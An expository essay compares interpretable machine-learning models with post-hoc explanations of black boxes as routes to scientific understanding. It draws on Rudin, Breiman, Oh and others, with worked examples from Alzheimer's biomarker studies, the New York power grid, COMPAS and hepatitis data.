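# Interpretable models and explained black boxes as ways of understanding the world

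## Interpretable models, explanations and two kinds of understanding

Machine learning is a family of methods in which a computer fits a predictive model to data instead of following rules that a person wrote in advance. Scientists use it to make forecasts, and increasingly also to learn about whatever produced the data, such as a disease, a climate or a galaxy. Learning about the source takes more than an accurate forecast, because scientists still have to get from the fitted model to a claim about the world. They can fit only models simple enough to read, or they can fit the most accurate model available, however complicated, and then apply a separate method to explain it. Researchers disagree about which approach teaches more about the world, and some think the choice matters less than the evidence that scientists gather outside the model.

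Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease are a convenient example, because one team tried both routes on the same data. Tsurumi, Cahill and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Plasma Protein Classification Models for Alzheimer’s Disease*, took an older dataset of 120 blood proteins and looked for the ones that separate patients from healthy people. They fitted their models on 83 people and tested them on 81 others. One of their methods, a form of regression that pushes the weights of unhelpful proteins to zero, kept only seven proteins. The finished model is a weighted sum:

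$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_7x_7$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that a person has the disease, each $x$ is the level of one protein, and each $b$ is a fitted weight. A reader can take in the whole model at once and see which proteins affect the estimate, in which direction and by how much.

The team also used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They ran it for 96 rounds. Nobody can follow that many trees together, so Tsurumi and colleagues computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Thirty-six proteins received a share of the prediction.

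The two models did about equally well on the test group. On the usual measure, the chance that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, the seven-protein sum scored 0.971 and XGBoost 0.965, a difference well within the margin of error. Four proteins appeared in all six models the team tried. But the samples were small, and the team had no outside group of patients to check the models on. It is also not obvious what the four proteins reveal about Alzheimer's. One of them is epidermal growth factor, which was lower in patients' blood in some earlier studies and higher in others.

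*Unraveling the role of proteins in dementia* (Gong, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 3,249 people in England for about ten years, during which 229 developed dementia. An interpretable regression, run on one protein at a time, identified two of 276 proteins, NEFL and RPS6KB1. XGBoost with SHAP values ranked the same two among its top three proteins. The team also investigated the proteins' role with Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment to test the direction of an influence. The evidence suggested that the disease influences NEFL, but RPS6KB1 lacked suitable variants, so its role remained unresolved. The regression and XGBoost had both found a useful early marker, but neither could have shown whether it was a marker or a cause.

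### Models that people can read, and models that need explaining

An interpretable model is a predictive model that a person can read and reason with directly, such as a short rule list, a sum of curves or an equation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes it as a model whose form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people already know about the subject. For example, the constraint might be that the estimated risk never falls as a certain measurement rises. Rudin doubts that a single definition can serve every field. Using few inputs often helps with tables of meaningful measurements, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but it is less useful for other kinds of data.

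A black box is a model too complicated for a person to follow. Rudin also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret, but secrecy is a separate matter. Scientists can usually inspect every number in the networks they train, but this doesn't help them much in understanding how the networks work. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), a review for physicists, compares a deep network to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output a person could work out in principle but not in practice.

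A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model that a separate method produces afterwards. The main kinds differ a good deal:

- A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the black box, either everywhere or, as with the popular method LIME, only for cases close to a chosen one.
- A feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs; Shapley values, which SHAP computes, credit each input with the average change it makes on joining the others, over every order in which the inputs could join.
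- A saliency map marks the pixels of an image where a small change would move the output most.
- A partial dependence plot traces the average prediction as one input moves through its range while the others keep their recorded values.
- A concept probe is a small model that tries to recover a known quantity, such as the mass of a spray of particles, from a network's internal activity, and its success proves only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.
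- Circuit analysis works out which internal parts of a network carry out a given computation and how they connect.

Rudin objects to using the word "explanation" for these methods. Outside machine learning, a scientific explanation describes how the world works, whereas these methods describe how a model works.

### The chain from phenomenon to explanation

A little notation keeps the two apart. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write $f$ for the true relation in nature between the inputs and the outcome. Training picks a model $h$, out of some family of candidates, to approximate $f$. An explanation method then takes $h$ and produces $g$, which approximates $h$:

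$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$$

Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. In the Alzheimer's example, $f$ is the actual relation between blood proteins and the disease, $h$ is the 96 rounds of trees, and $g$ is the table of SHAP values.

Scientists check the two links in different ways. They check whether $h$ is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happened. They check how faithful $g$ is, meaning how correctly it reports what $h$ computes, by comparing it with the model. The seven-protein sum needs no $g$, because a person reads $h$ directly. An interpretable model therefore removes the link between explanation and model, but scientists still have to check the link between model and world.

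Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, points out that a readable $h$ has to come from a restricted family, whereas a scientist who plans to explain the model afterwards can choose $h$ from a much wider one. The wider family may contain a closer match to $f$, but the explanation then adds a second approximation. In the Alzheimer's data, the restriction caused no measurable loss.

Oh and Jin argue that even if both links were perfect, a scientist could not conclude that the phenomenon works the way the explanation describes. They imagine two models that give the right answer for every possible input, one by steps that mirror those in nature and the other by quite different steps. A faithful explanation of either model correctly reports that model's steps. A scientist who has only one of the models, and can check only its reliability and the explanation's faithfulness, cannot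 tell which kind of model it is, because neither check compares the model's steps with nature's. More detail in $g$ does not help. A circuit-level account is more informative than a list of attributions, but the extra information is about the network.

Oh and Jin aim this argument at black boxes, but the part about $f$ and $h$ applies just as well to models that people can read. The seven weights show the model's whole structure but do not settle whether Alzheimer's works through those seven proteins. Both cases lack evidence that ties the model to its subject, a lack that the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Oh and Jin still accept that a faithful account of a reliable model can supply a hypothesis about the phenomenon, provided that prior theory, comparable systems or a possible experiment gives some independent reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

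### What it takes to understand a phenomenon

Oh distinguishes model understanding from phenomenon understanding. Model understanding is a grasp of how the model works, including what it computes from its inputs, what it has stored, and where it draws its boundaries. Phenomenon understanding is a grasp of how the thing the model was trained on works. Computer scientists often want model understanding for its own sake, while a biologist using the same network usually wants to know about cells. Some medical papers now make the distinction explicit. A blood-test paper, *Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol*, presents its SHAP values as explanations of the fitted model's behaviour and not as evidence of causes. A pancreatic cancer paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence identifies circulating microRNA candidate biomarkers*, gives the same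 warning about its SHAP values.

Phenomenon understanding comes in degrees. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, distinguish explanatory understanding, or knowing why something happens, from objectual understanding, a grasp of a whole subject that may not require an explanation. Knowing which proteins are associated with dementia, and how strongly, is plausibly a modest degree of objectual understanding, though it falls well short of knowing why people get dementia.

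One sign of a fuller understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the ability to predict how the target would behave in circumstances that have not occurred as a central feature of scientific understanding. Anyone can find out what a fitted model would predict for a patient if her NEFL reading were half as high by changing the number and running the model again. It is easy to mistake that prediction for what would happen to her if a drug halved the NEFL in her blood. The effect of lowering NEFL depends on whether it does anything to the brain, and the genetic evidence from Gong and colleagues suggests that its level is a consequence of the disease.

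The philosopher Henk de Regt has proposed a more exact standard, which *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates and tries out on nine disciplines. By this standard, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". For example, Gambhir and colleagues note that a physicist can tell from the form of Newton's law of gravity alone that closed orbits are possible, whatever the strength of gravity.

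De Regt and colleagues treat passing the no-calculation test as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and they consider the test suited mainly to quantitative theories. The result also depends on who takes the test, since a trained physicist foresees consequences that a beginner does not. Models outside machine learning can fail it too. For example, astrophysicists simulate stars using known physics and may still be unable to see which assumption produced which result.

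If a fitted model is treated as the theory, the seven-protein sum is easily intelligible, because raising a protein with a positive weight raises the estimated risk whatever the levels of the other six. Ninety-six rounds of trees are not intelligible, and a table of SHAP values only partly fixes this. But intelligibility is only one of de Regt's requirements. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) gives a shorter version of his standard, under which a phenomenon can be understood if an intelligible theory of it exists. This version omits the fit with observation, so it does not by itself exclude a theory that is clear and wrong. Readable models make that a real risk, which is a reason to prefer the full version.

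People who understand something can also apply that understanding to new cases. Newton's law of gravitation applies to planets that nobody has observed yet, and its form shows that it will break down as the distance between two bodies approaches zero. Tsurumi and colleagues did a small test of this by applying their models to people with mild cognitive impairment, a group absent from the training data. Of the 22 people who later developed Alzheimer's, the seven-protein sum flagged 19 and XGBoost flagged 17, a difference too small to mean much. The models also flagged many of the 17 people whose impairment had not progressed. Some of these people may have developed Alzheimer's after the study ended, as the team acknowledges. If not, the models had captured the difference between sick and healthy people but little about the course of the disease.

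### Two words with several meanings

Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" in conflicting ways. Rudin treats interpretable models as the goal and "explainable" machine learning, which attaches an explanation to a black box, as a poor substitute. Gambhir and colleagues nearly reverse this ranking. They propose calling a model interpretable to the extent that people can follow or approximate its inner workings, and explainable if people can connect what they have found in it to existing knowledge of the subject. Astronomers, for instance, use simple empirical curves to describe how dark matter thins out from the centre of a galaxy's halo. They know exactly how each parameter changes the curve but cannot say why the curve has that shape, so the model is interpretable but not explainable. On this proposal, explainability is harder to achieve and generally requires some interpretability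 first.

The proposal usefully gives separate names to structure and content, a distinction close to the one between model understanding and phenomenon understanding. But there are many competing proposals. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call any translation of machine-learned concepts into human language interpretation, whether it covers a network's internal mechanism or only its overall behaviour, and whether it covers one case or all of them. Beisbart and Räz discuss a suggestion by Erasmus and colleagues that explanations of networks are easy to obtain and that interpretation is the extra work of making them understandable. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction arbitrary, see no agreement on any other, and treat the two words as synonyms.

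Authors also disagree about the opening example. Tsurumi and colleagues write that SHAP values make XGBoost interpretable, and Gambhir and colleagues place collections of decision trees on the interpretable side of their scale, while Rudin lists boosted trees among the complex models. From here on, "interpretable" describes only a model whose own form a person can read and reason with. By this definition, XGBoost with SHAP values is an explained black box. The word "explainable" appears only in discussions of how an author uses it.

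## The case for building an interpretable model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models when the stakes are high, instead of explaining black boxes. She is concerned with decisions about bail, parole, loans and medical care, and with finding faults in models. The explanations she criticises describe models, not the world, so her argument needs further steps to support a claim about what scientists can learn from data.

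Rudin first considers an explanation that gives the same answer as its black box for every possible input. In the notation of the previous section, if $g$ equals $h$ everywhere and people can read $g$, then $g$ is itself an interpretable model and nobody needs $h$. So if the black box is still needed, its explanation must differ from it for some inputs. Rudin then considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. Users cannot be certain which cases it gets wrong, so she concludes that they cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

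An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this was a mistake, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Suppose the score drops steeply with age through the early twenties and then levels off. A straight line cannot fit that curve, and if defendants of different races also differ in age, adding race to the model can reduce the error. The linear model would then match the scores fairly well while relying on an input that COMPAS ignores. Rudin presents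 this as a possibility, since the COMPAS formula is secret.

COMPAS is an odd example of a black box, because its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company published it. But an imitation can also use different variables from the original when the original really is too complicated to follow. If a biologist imitates a neural network with a small model, the small model may use one protein while the network uses another that rises and falls with it. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

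She also complains that some explanations leave out too much to be useful. In one of her examples, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of the same photograph, so they don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

### Whether an imperfect explanation deserves distrust

Rudin's point about copies works well against surrogate models, whose purpose is to reproduce the black box's output. It has less force against other kinds of explanation. For example, the statement "raising this input never lowers the prediction" can be exactly true of a network and might be useful to a scientist, even though nobody could rebuild the network from it alone.

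The step from "wrong somewhere" to "cannot be trusted" is weaker. Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the black box on a case can check whether they agree, so users can find out which tenth is bad. This check is only partial, because the two may reach the same answer from different inputs. Distrust of the explanation also doesn't obviously carry over to the black box. Scientists measure a model's accuracy on data it was not trained on, and a bad explanation does not change the result. But without a good explanation, they have one less reason to expect the model to keep working when conditions change.

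Interpretable models also approximate nature and get some cases wrong, so if any error justified distrust, nobody could trust them either. It seems more sensible to ask how large the errors are, where they fall and what the user wants to do. An explanation that agrees with its black box in 90% of cases still misleads a prisoner whose case is in the other 10%. The same agreement may be enough for an ecologist who wants to know whether a plant generally prefers wet ground, unless the disagreements cluster in the habitats she cares about. Rudin's conclusion is therefore most convincing for the individual, high-stakes decisions she wrote about. For scientific uses, a lot depends on how faithful particular explanation methods prove to be when researchers test them.

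### What scientists can do with a model they can read

Another argument for interpretable models, more directly about the world, is that scientists who can read the parts of a model can compare each part with what they already know and change it if it looks wrong. Wetzel and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting interpretable models in physics, because researchers can then check that predictions rest on meaningful patterns and not on artefacts of the data. For example, a curve in which a known poison appears to lower the death rate would make a toxicologist re-examine how the data were produced.

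Readable models also make it easier to bring in facts from outside the dataset. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know it is missing. Scientists often have to add outside facts too. Suppose the team with the seven-protein formula for Alzheimer's disease learned that a common drug raises the level of one of those proteins. They could use that protein's weight to calculate how far the drug would shift the estimate, and the shift would be the same for every patient on the log-odds scale. In the model with 96 rounds of trees, the shift could depend on each patient's other proteins.

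Rudin's main evidence that reading a model helps comes from New York's electrical grid. Researchers at Columbia University began working with the power company Con Edison in 2004 to predict which cables would fail and which manholes would smoke, catch fire or explode. The data were messy and included accounting records on cables from as far back as the 1890s and shorthand notes by dispatchers, who had written "service box" in at least 38 ways. The team's first attempt to match cables to manholes worked for only about half of the cable records.

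Rudin reports that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, repairing the data and fitting the models again, and the most accurate models they found were sparse, with inputs that were meaningful to the engineers. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues) describes some of the faults they had to remove from the data. In some cases the models had made perfect predictions because confusion over time zones made the consequences of a failure appear to come before it. The records of neutral cables, which carry no current, were also misleading. Crews often installed more of these cables after a serious event, so a high share of them in a manhole indicated past trouble but not necessarily future trouble. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues,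 2009) presents a tool that profiled individual manholes and helped the team remove outliers and falsely predictive inputs of this kind.

The project also taught the team that manhole events are almost impossible to time to within 60 days, the forecast period the engineers had expected to be useful. Insulation can take months or years to break down, so the team switched to forecasts for a whole year. In a blind test on the Bronx, the 10% of manholes that the model ranked most at risk included 8 of the 18 that had a serious event in 2009.

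The grid case is good evidence that understanding the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. It is weaker evidence against explained black boxes, because no second team tried to clean the same records using a black box and SHAP values. Ordinary data checks revealed some of the faults, such as cables too long to be real, and a feature attribution might well have drawn attention to the neutral cables. Rudin makes a similar concession about a network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's health. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed the problem.

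### How computers fit readable models

Rudin admits that interpretable models take more work. Someone has to decide what makes a model readable in a given field, and a computer then has to search for an accurate model that meets that restriction, which is usually harder than searching without it.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. Older programs added one rule at a time and later pruned some away. Rudin says that this can leave 200 conditions where five would have done as well. The CORELS algorithm instead looks for the best list overall, by minimising

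$$\frac{\text{number of errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and the best list of three rules makes 340 errors. Its score is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that reduced the errors to 335 would bring the score to 0.375, which is worse, so CORELS would leave it out. A rule has to correct at least ten cases to be worth its price.

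There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out whole groups at once. For example, if the opening rules of a list already make enough errors to score worse than the best complete list found so far, adding more rules cannot make it the best, and the program can skip every list that begins that way. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found the best list in under a minute. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that its error rate on the same data is similar.

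An additive model gives each input a curve of its own and adds up the heights of the curves:

$$f(x) = \alpha + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

*ML interpretability* (Räz 2024) describes backfitting, the usual way to fit an additive model. For a model that predicts crop yield from temperature and rainfall, the program sets $\alpha$ to the average yield, say 5 tonnes, and starts with a rough curve for each input. Suppose a hot, wet field yields 6 tonnes and the temperature curve currently subtracts 1 tonne for heat. That leaves 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 tonnes for rainfall to account for. The program computes this remainder for every field and draws a smooth curve through the remainders to get a new rainfall curve. It then holds that curve fixed and redraws the temperature curve in the same way, alternating between the two until they stop changing.

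The farmer can then look at the rainfall curve alone, because in an additive model the effect of extra rain on the prediction does not depend on the temperature. This is also the model's main weakness, because if rain helps crops only in hot weather, adding two separate curves cannot show it. People who fit these models can add terms for chosen pairs of inputs, but the model becomes somewhat harder to read.

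Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits the data. Many programs keep a population of candidate equations, alter and recombine the better ones, and penalise length. Others start from a fixed library of terms and look for a small subset that fits. Suppose a ball falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three, and the candidate terms are $t$, $t^2$ and $\sin t$. The best fit gives $t^2$ a weight of 4.9 and the other terms a weight of zero, so the program returns $d = 4.9t^2$. A physicist would recognise 4.9 as half the acceleration due to gravity. Real data are noisier, and many equations fit them about equally well, so the programs need a preference for short ones.

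*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to choose the candidate terms. The language model generates about ten terms from a description of the variables, then about five more in each later round. An ordinary linear regression gives each term a weight. The program then scores each term by setting its weight to zero, leaving the other weights unchanged, and measuring how much the error rises on held-out data. It keeps the six highest-scoring terms and gives the language model a list of which terms it kept and dropped. A tree search runs this cycle along several branches, so one poor early choice does not spoil the result.

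This method combines the two approaches, because a black box proposes the terms but the finished equation is a weighted sum that anyone can read. Researchers can test a term without knowing why the language model suggested it. In genomic data, the method produced a new hypothesis linking DNA methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, to the pausing of an enzyme that copies genes into RNA. A laboratory experiment later supported the hypothesis.

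### Whether explanatory structure can wait until after training

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that training a large network first and looking for the rules or equations inside it afterwards will often fail. The paper treats scientific explanation as accounting for many observations with a few reusable mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of variables together with a transformation that acts on them. Hooke's law, for example, relates a spring's stiffness and the distance it has stretched to a force, and the same law works for a kitchen scale and a car's suspension.

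Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting well, so it doesn't favour reusable mechanisms over a patchwork of shortcuts that happen to work on the training data. If the network learns the shortcuts, even a perfect explanation of it will describe only those shortcuts. Posner and colleagues conclude that scientists have to encourage explanatory structure during training, because they cannot simply extract it later.

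Posner and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether networks learn mechanisms. Researchers have found features inside networks trained on proteins that match known binding sites. But in networks trained on single cells, the patterns researchers examined reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others. Another network predicted the paths of planets accurately without having learned Newton's mechanics. These failures show that a network can predict well without learning a mechanism, but they don't rule out that some networks do learn one. Posner and colleagues leave open whether larger networks with more data would eventually do so unaided.

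They propose a design called Mechanistic World Models. A world model forecasts how its surroundings will change. Theirs would use a shared library of mechanisms, each with slots for certain types of variable, such as a position or a mass. To model a new system, it would work out which of the system's variables go in which slots, and would learn a new mechanism only when the existing ones did not fit. Training would reward it for using few mechanisms and for recombining those it had. New evidence could then revise one mechanism without changing the others.

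This is more ambitious than symbolic regression, which Posner and colleagues criticise for needing the right variables from the start and for usually looking for one law for one phenomenon. Symbolic regression's successes so far are mostly rediscoveries of known equations for isolated physical systems. Their own design is still a proposal, though, and a training method that favours compact mechanisms could also settle on false ones.

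### Simple models, readable models and real quantities

All of these methods make models readable by keeping them simple, but Räz argues that simplicity and readability are less closely connected than they seem. He compares linear models with decision trees, which most computer scientists consider easy to read, and finds that people read them in different ways. In a linear model, a given change in one input has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. A decision tree divides the cases into regions and gives each region its own prediction. A reader can't infer the prediction in one region from the prediction in another, so they have to start with the whole tree. This works only for small trees. A tree that keeps growing can fit any finite dataset perfectly, but it is then too large for anyone to grasp as a whole.

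Räz finds that readability depends on at least four things: how many inputs there are, how large the model is, how irregular the curves for single inputs are, and how intricately the inputs interact. No single score combines them well. An additive model allows elaborate curves but no interactions, while a small tree can contain fairly complex interactions and still be easy to follow. We therefore can't assume that people will understand a model just because it is called simple.

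I don't think this does much damage to the case for interpretable models, and neither does Räz.

He says that we can state clearly, for any given kind of model, what a reader can grasp and how. Deep networks do badly on all four counts. If accuracy and everything else were equal, he would prefer a model that people can grasp as a whole to explanations of single predictions.

Räz deliberately leaves aside whether a model represents anything in the world, and this is where interpretable models face a harder objection. He mentions a point by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, that the weights in a linear model can change a great deal with the choice of inputs and the way someone has prepared them. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are almost equal in every recorded case, and the outcome is about twice either one. Then these four models make nearly the same predictions:

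$$2x_1 \qquad 2x_2 \qquad x_1 + x_2 \qquad 5x_1 - 3x_2$$

All four are readable, but $x_2$ has no role in the first, carries half the weight in the third, and appears to lower the outcome in the fourth. A scientist who had fitted only one of them could easily mistake its weights for facts about nature.

Rudin regards the problem partly as an advantage, because experts can choose whichever accurate model makes most sense to them. She also says that when a model is purely predictive, nobody assumes it represents how outcomes come about, and the importance of an input in it does not reflect a causal relationship. That is reasonable for predicting arrests. But an expert who wants to know what $x_2$ does, and chooses the formula that looks most sensible, will mostly confirm what she already believed. She would need cases in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ don't vary together, or an experiment that changes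 one and holds the other fixed.

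## The case for explaining the most accurate model

Other researchers prefer to fit the most accurate model they can find, whether or not it is readable, and examine it afterwards. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) made an early and influential argument for this approach by dividing his profession into two cultures. The first, which he thought included 98% of statisticians, assumes a formula for how nature produces the data, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, and uses the data to estimate the weights. The second treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts the outcomes well.

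Breiman objected to statisticians drawing conclusions about nature from a model's weights without checking that the model resembled nature, not to readable models themselves. The standard tests of fit were little help. In one simulation with seven inputs, he added curvature in controlled amounts, and the tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to test a model on cases it had not seen and count its mistakes. If it predicted barely better than guesswork, he saw little reason to believe what it seemed to show about the mechanism.

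Breiman's main example is a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that doctors are used to reading, was wrong 17.4% of the time. Its largest weights, relative to their uncertainty, were on variables 7 and 11. When Breiman refitted the regression with only those two variables, the error rose to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone.

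He then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree learns from a random resample of the patients and chooses each of its questions from a random selection of the variables. The forest was wrong 12.3% of the time. To see which variables mattered, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients that a tree had not learned from, and measured how much the error increased. Shuffling variable 12 or 17 increased it the most. A forest that used either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better, because the two are highly correlated.

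This correlation also explained an earlier result. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Brad Efron had repeated a selection of important variables on 500 resamples of the same patients. None of the four variables from an earlier analysis was selected in more than 60% of the resamples, so they advised against taking the selection too seriously. Breiman pointed out that variables 12 and 17 can stand in for each other. A procedure that selects one tends to drop the other, so neither is selected often even though the information they share is important.

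The example is good evidence against that regression but weaker evidence against readable models. Breiman also ran a logistic regression on variable 12 alone. Its error was 15.7%, lower than with all 19 variables and close to that of a forest using the same variable. So a formula with a single input did fairly well once Breiman knew from the forest which input to use. The sample is also small, so the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% comes to about eight patients.

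Several statisticians replied to the paper. Efron asked in what sense a variable is "important". Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores, thought that whenever a variable is important in an accurate black box, someone could build an equally accurate black box without that variable. Breiman conceded that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition. David Cox objected that scientists often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used X-rays 10% less. He thought these predictions were shaky without some understanding of the process. Breiman agreed, and accepted that simple models are useful for such predictions.

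### Questioning the model as a whole

One way to deal with Efron's question is to define the quantity of interest without mentioning any model, and then use the model to estimate it. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work this out in detail. Their example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who has records of students in Portuguese schools and wants to know how language skills and mathematical skills are related. She first fits a linear model:

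$$\text{predicted mathematics grade} = 10.46 + 0.77\,(x_p - 12.55)$$

Here $x_p$ is a student's grade in Portuguese, out of 20, and 12.55 is the average. Each part of this model represents something. A student with an average Portuguese grade should get about 10.46 in mathematics, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with about 0.77 more points in mathematics.

Laura then trains a neural network on everything in the records, including age and parents' education, and the average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9. The network has many more inputs than the linear model, so the improvement doesn't show that she needed a network. None of the network's weights can be interpreted alone, because whether a large weight raises or lowers the predicted grade depends on all the others. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that studying the parts more closely would change this. For example, one unit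 in an image network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

They propose to treat the network as representing something only as a whole. If training penalises squared error, then the best possible predictor, $m$, gives the average outcome among all cases that share the same inputs:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$$

This average is a fact about students and doesn't depend on which model Laura uses. If training has gone well, her network, $\hat m$, approximates it. She can then use $\hat m$ to estimate the answer to any question she could answer from $m$.

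Laura's question is what mathematics grade to expect from a student with a given Portuguese grade. The network needs all the other inputs too, so she averages its predictions over the students who have that Portuguese grade:

$$g(\hat m)(x_p) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-p}\mid X_p}\big[\hat m(X) \mid X_p = x_p\big]$$

$X_{-p}$ stands for every input except the Portuguese grade. The result is called a conditional partial dependence curve. If three students had a 14 in Portuguese and the network predicted mathematics grades of 11, 12 and 16 for them, the curve's height at 14 would be the average of those predictions, 13. If the best predictor replaced the network, the curve would be exactly the average mathematics grade for each Portuguese grade.

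An ordinary partial dependence plot would instead give every student a 14, including students whose other records make a 14 very unlikely. Freiesleben and colleagues think unrealistic cases are useful for auditing a model but not for learning about the world. The two curves can differ a lot. Suppose the network ignores the Portuguese grade and relies on hours of study, and students who study more also do better in Portuguese. The ordinary plot is then flat, but the conditional curve rises. Someone who took the conditional curve to show what the network uses would be making the kind of mistake Rudin saw in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The conditional curve is right for Laura, because she asked how the two grades go together.

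Laura also has to report how uncertain the curve is. It has model error because her network is not the best possible predictor, and estimation error because she averages over a limited number of students. She can estimate the variation from both by retraining the network on resampled data, averaging over different samples of students, and measuring how much the curve moves. In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from the model. The curve is trustworthy for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17. Outside that range there are few students, and the true values could be far from the curve.

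Even this margin of error assumes that if Laura could repeat the training method on many fresh datasets, it would arrive at the best predictor on average. Nobody can test that assumption. If the method smooths out a real bend in the relationship every time, the retrained networks will give similar predictions, and the margin will be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

Laura may not need the network, since she could average the students' actual mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to compute the answer. They expect models to help most when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future, so that predictions can fill in the missing outcomes. Their approach is also difficult to apply to images, because scientists rarely ask about single pixels. The curve shows only an association, so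 Laura can't use it to learn whether lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's mathematics.

Their framework also suggests refining Breiman's rule about weak predictions so that a high error counts against a model only if a better one was possible. If the inputs contain little information about the outcome, even the best possible predictor will make many mistakes, and scientists may want to know that the inputs are this uninformative. Scientists can't directly measure how far a model falls short of the best predictor, but a more accurate model shows that it does fall short. The regression's 17.4% error on the hepatitis patients might have looked like the best possible until the forest achieved 12.3%.

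### Approximate explanations and tested claims

Unlike Laura's curve, surrogate models have to imitate a black box, and Rudin objects that they will inevitably get some cases wrong. Oh accepts this but argues that they can still be useful for science. Scientists often learn from accounts that are true only within limits, as long as they know where those accounts are wrong and test what follows from them. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", because philosophers call an explanation factive if it has to be entirely true.

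Oh also stresses that an explanation produces knowledge about the world only with further work. Specialists draw an idea about the phenomenon from the explanation, turn it into something they can measure, and may change how they interpret the model based on the measurements.

The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who applied neural networks to stained sections of human pancreas and used several explanation methods to see which parts of the tissue mattered. Diabetes research tends to concentrate on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied mainly on two other kinds of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also led the team to look at fat cells near the islets, the clusters where the hormone-producing cells sit. They measured the distances and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, islets were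 significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

Once the team had measured the distances, it no longer mattered much whether the explanations had been faithful to the network. Unfaithful explanations could have led the researchers to measure the wrong thing, but could not have changed the distances. The result about beta cells is less direct evidence about the disease, because it concerns which markers helped a network make predictions, and these could be consequences of the disease, as NEFL seems to be in dementia. Oh also treats the idea that signals from fat cells affect the islets as a hypothesis.

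Oh also argues that readable models are themselves approximate, so anyone willing to learn from one should be willing to learn from an approximate explanation. But the explanation's errors can either add to those of the black box or cancel them. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, and the black box is right on 90% of them. If the outcome is yes or no, the surrogate could be right every time, if it disagrees only where the black box is wrong, or only 80% of the time, if it disagrees only where the black box is right. The scientist can find out how accurate the surrogate is by testing it on real outcomes. If it does well, she has an interpretable model and needed the black box only to find it.

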